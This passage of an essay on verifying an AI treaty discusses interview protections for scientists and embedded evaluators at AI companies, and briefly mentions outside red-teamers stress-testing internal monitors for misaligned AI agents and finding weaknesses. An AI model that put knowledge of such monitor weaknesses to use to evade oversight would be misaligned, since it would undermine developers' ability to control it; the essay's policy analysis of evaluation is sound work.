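Governments have punished scientists for talking to foreigners, so protection has to continue after the interview. It should be the same for everyone who attends, because special treatment would identify those who had said something useful. Inspectors could see each person again after six months and ask about dismissals or unexplained absences. Any interviewee could have the right to move abroad with her family. But many people with nothing to report might leave, and a state that feared losing its researchers might refuse to sign the agreement.

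Scher also suggests that political leaders publicly declare banned research a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration could help a researcher who feels bound by orders, but it would do little if her superiors privately told her to ignore it.

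### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies already let some outsiders question their staff. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have workspace and equipment in the company's offices. They can presumably talk to staff during normal work, so a conversation with them need not look unusual.

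OpenAI also let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks stress-testing its internal system for detecting misaligned AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing a finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, which staff can explain. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

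The terms of access have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

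A treaty inspectorate could adopt the rule on disclosing redactions, but the rule would probably not satisfy a rival government. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If China redacted most of what inspectors had learned from its researchers, the United States would want at least some of its own experts to see the originals.

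Before the new access began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties might make people more candid, but they also make a favourable report less convincing. The point about revocable access matters most for a treaty, because a company or state with something to hide could end the arrangement.

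Embedded evaluation is also voluntary and, in these cases, largely domestic. Anthropic invited METR because it wanted to be publicly accountable, and an employee who talks to METR doesn't normally risk an espionage charge. Cooperation at these companies is therefore weak evidence that researchers on a secret government project would talk to foreign inspectors.

The companies could still be good places to test an interview protocol. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has already let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its monitoring systems. In a similar exercise, a company could tell 40 volunteers about a fictional violation, offer them a large bonus for keeping it secret, and let evaluators interview a random sample of staff. The result would probably overstate how often state scientists would reveal a real violation, but it would replace the invented value of *q* with a measured one. Interviews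 with the other staff would show how often honest people contradict the logs.
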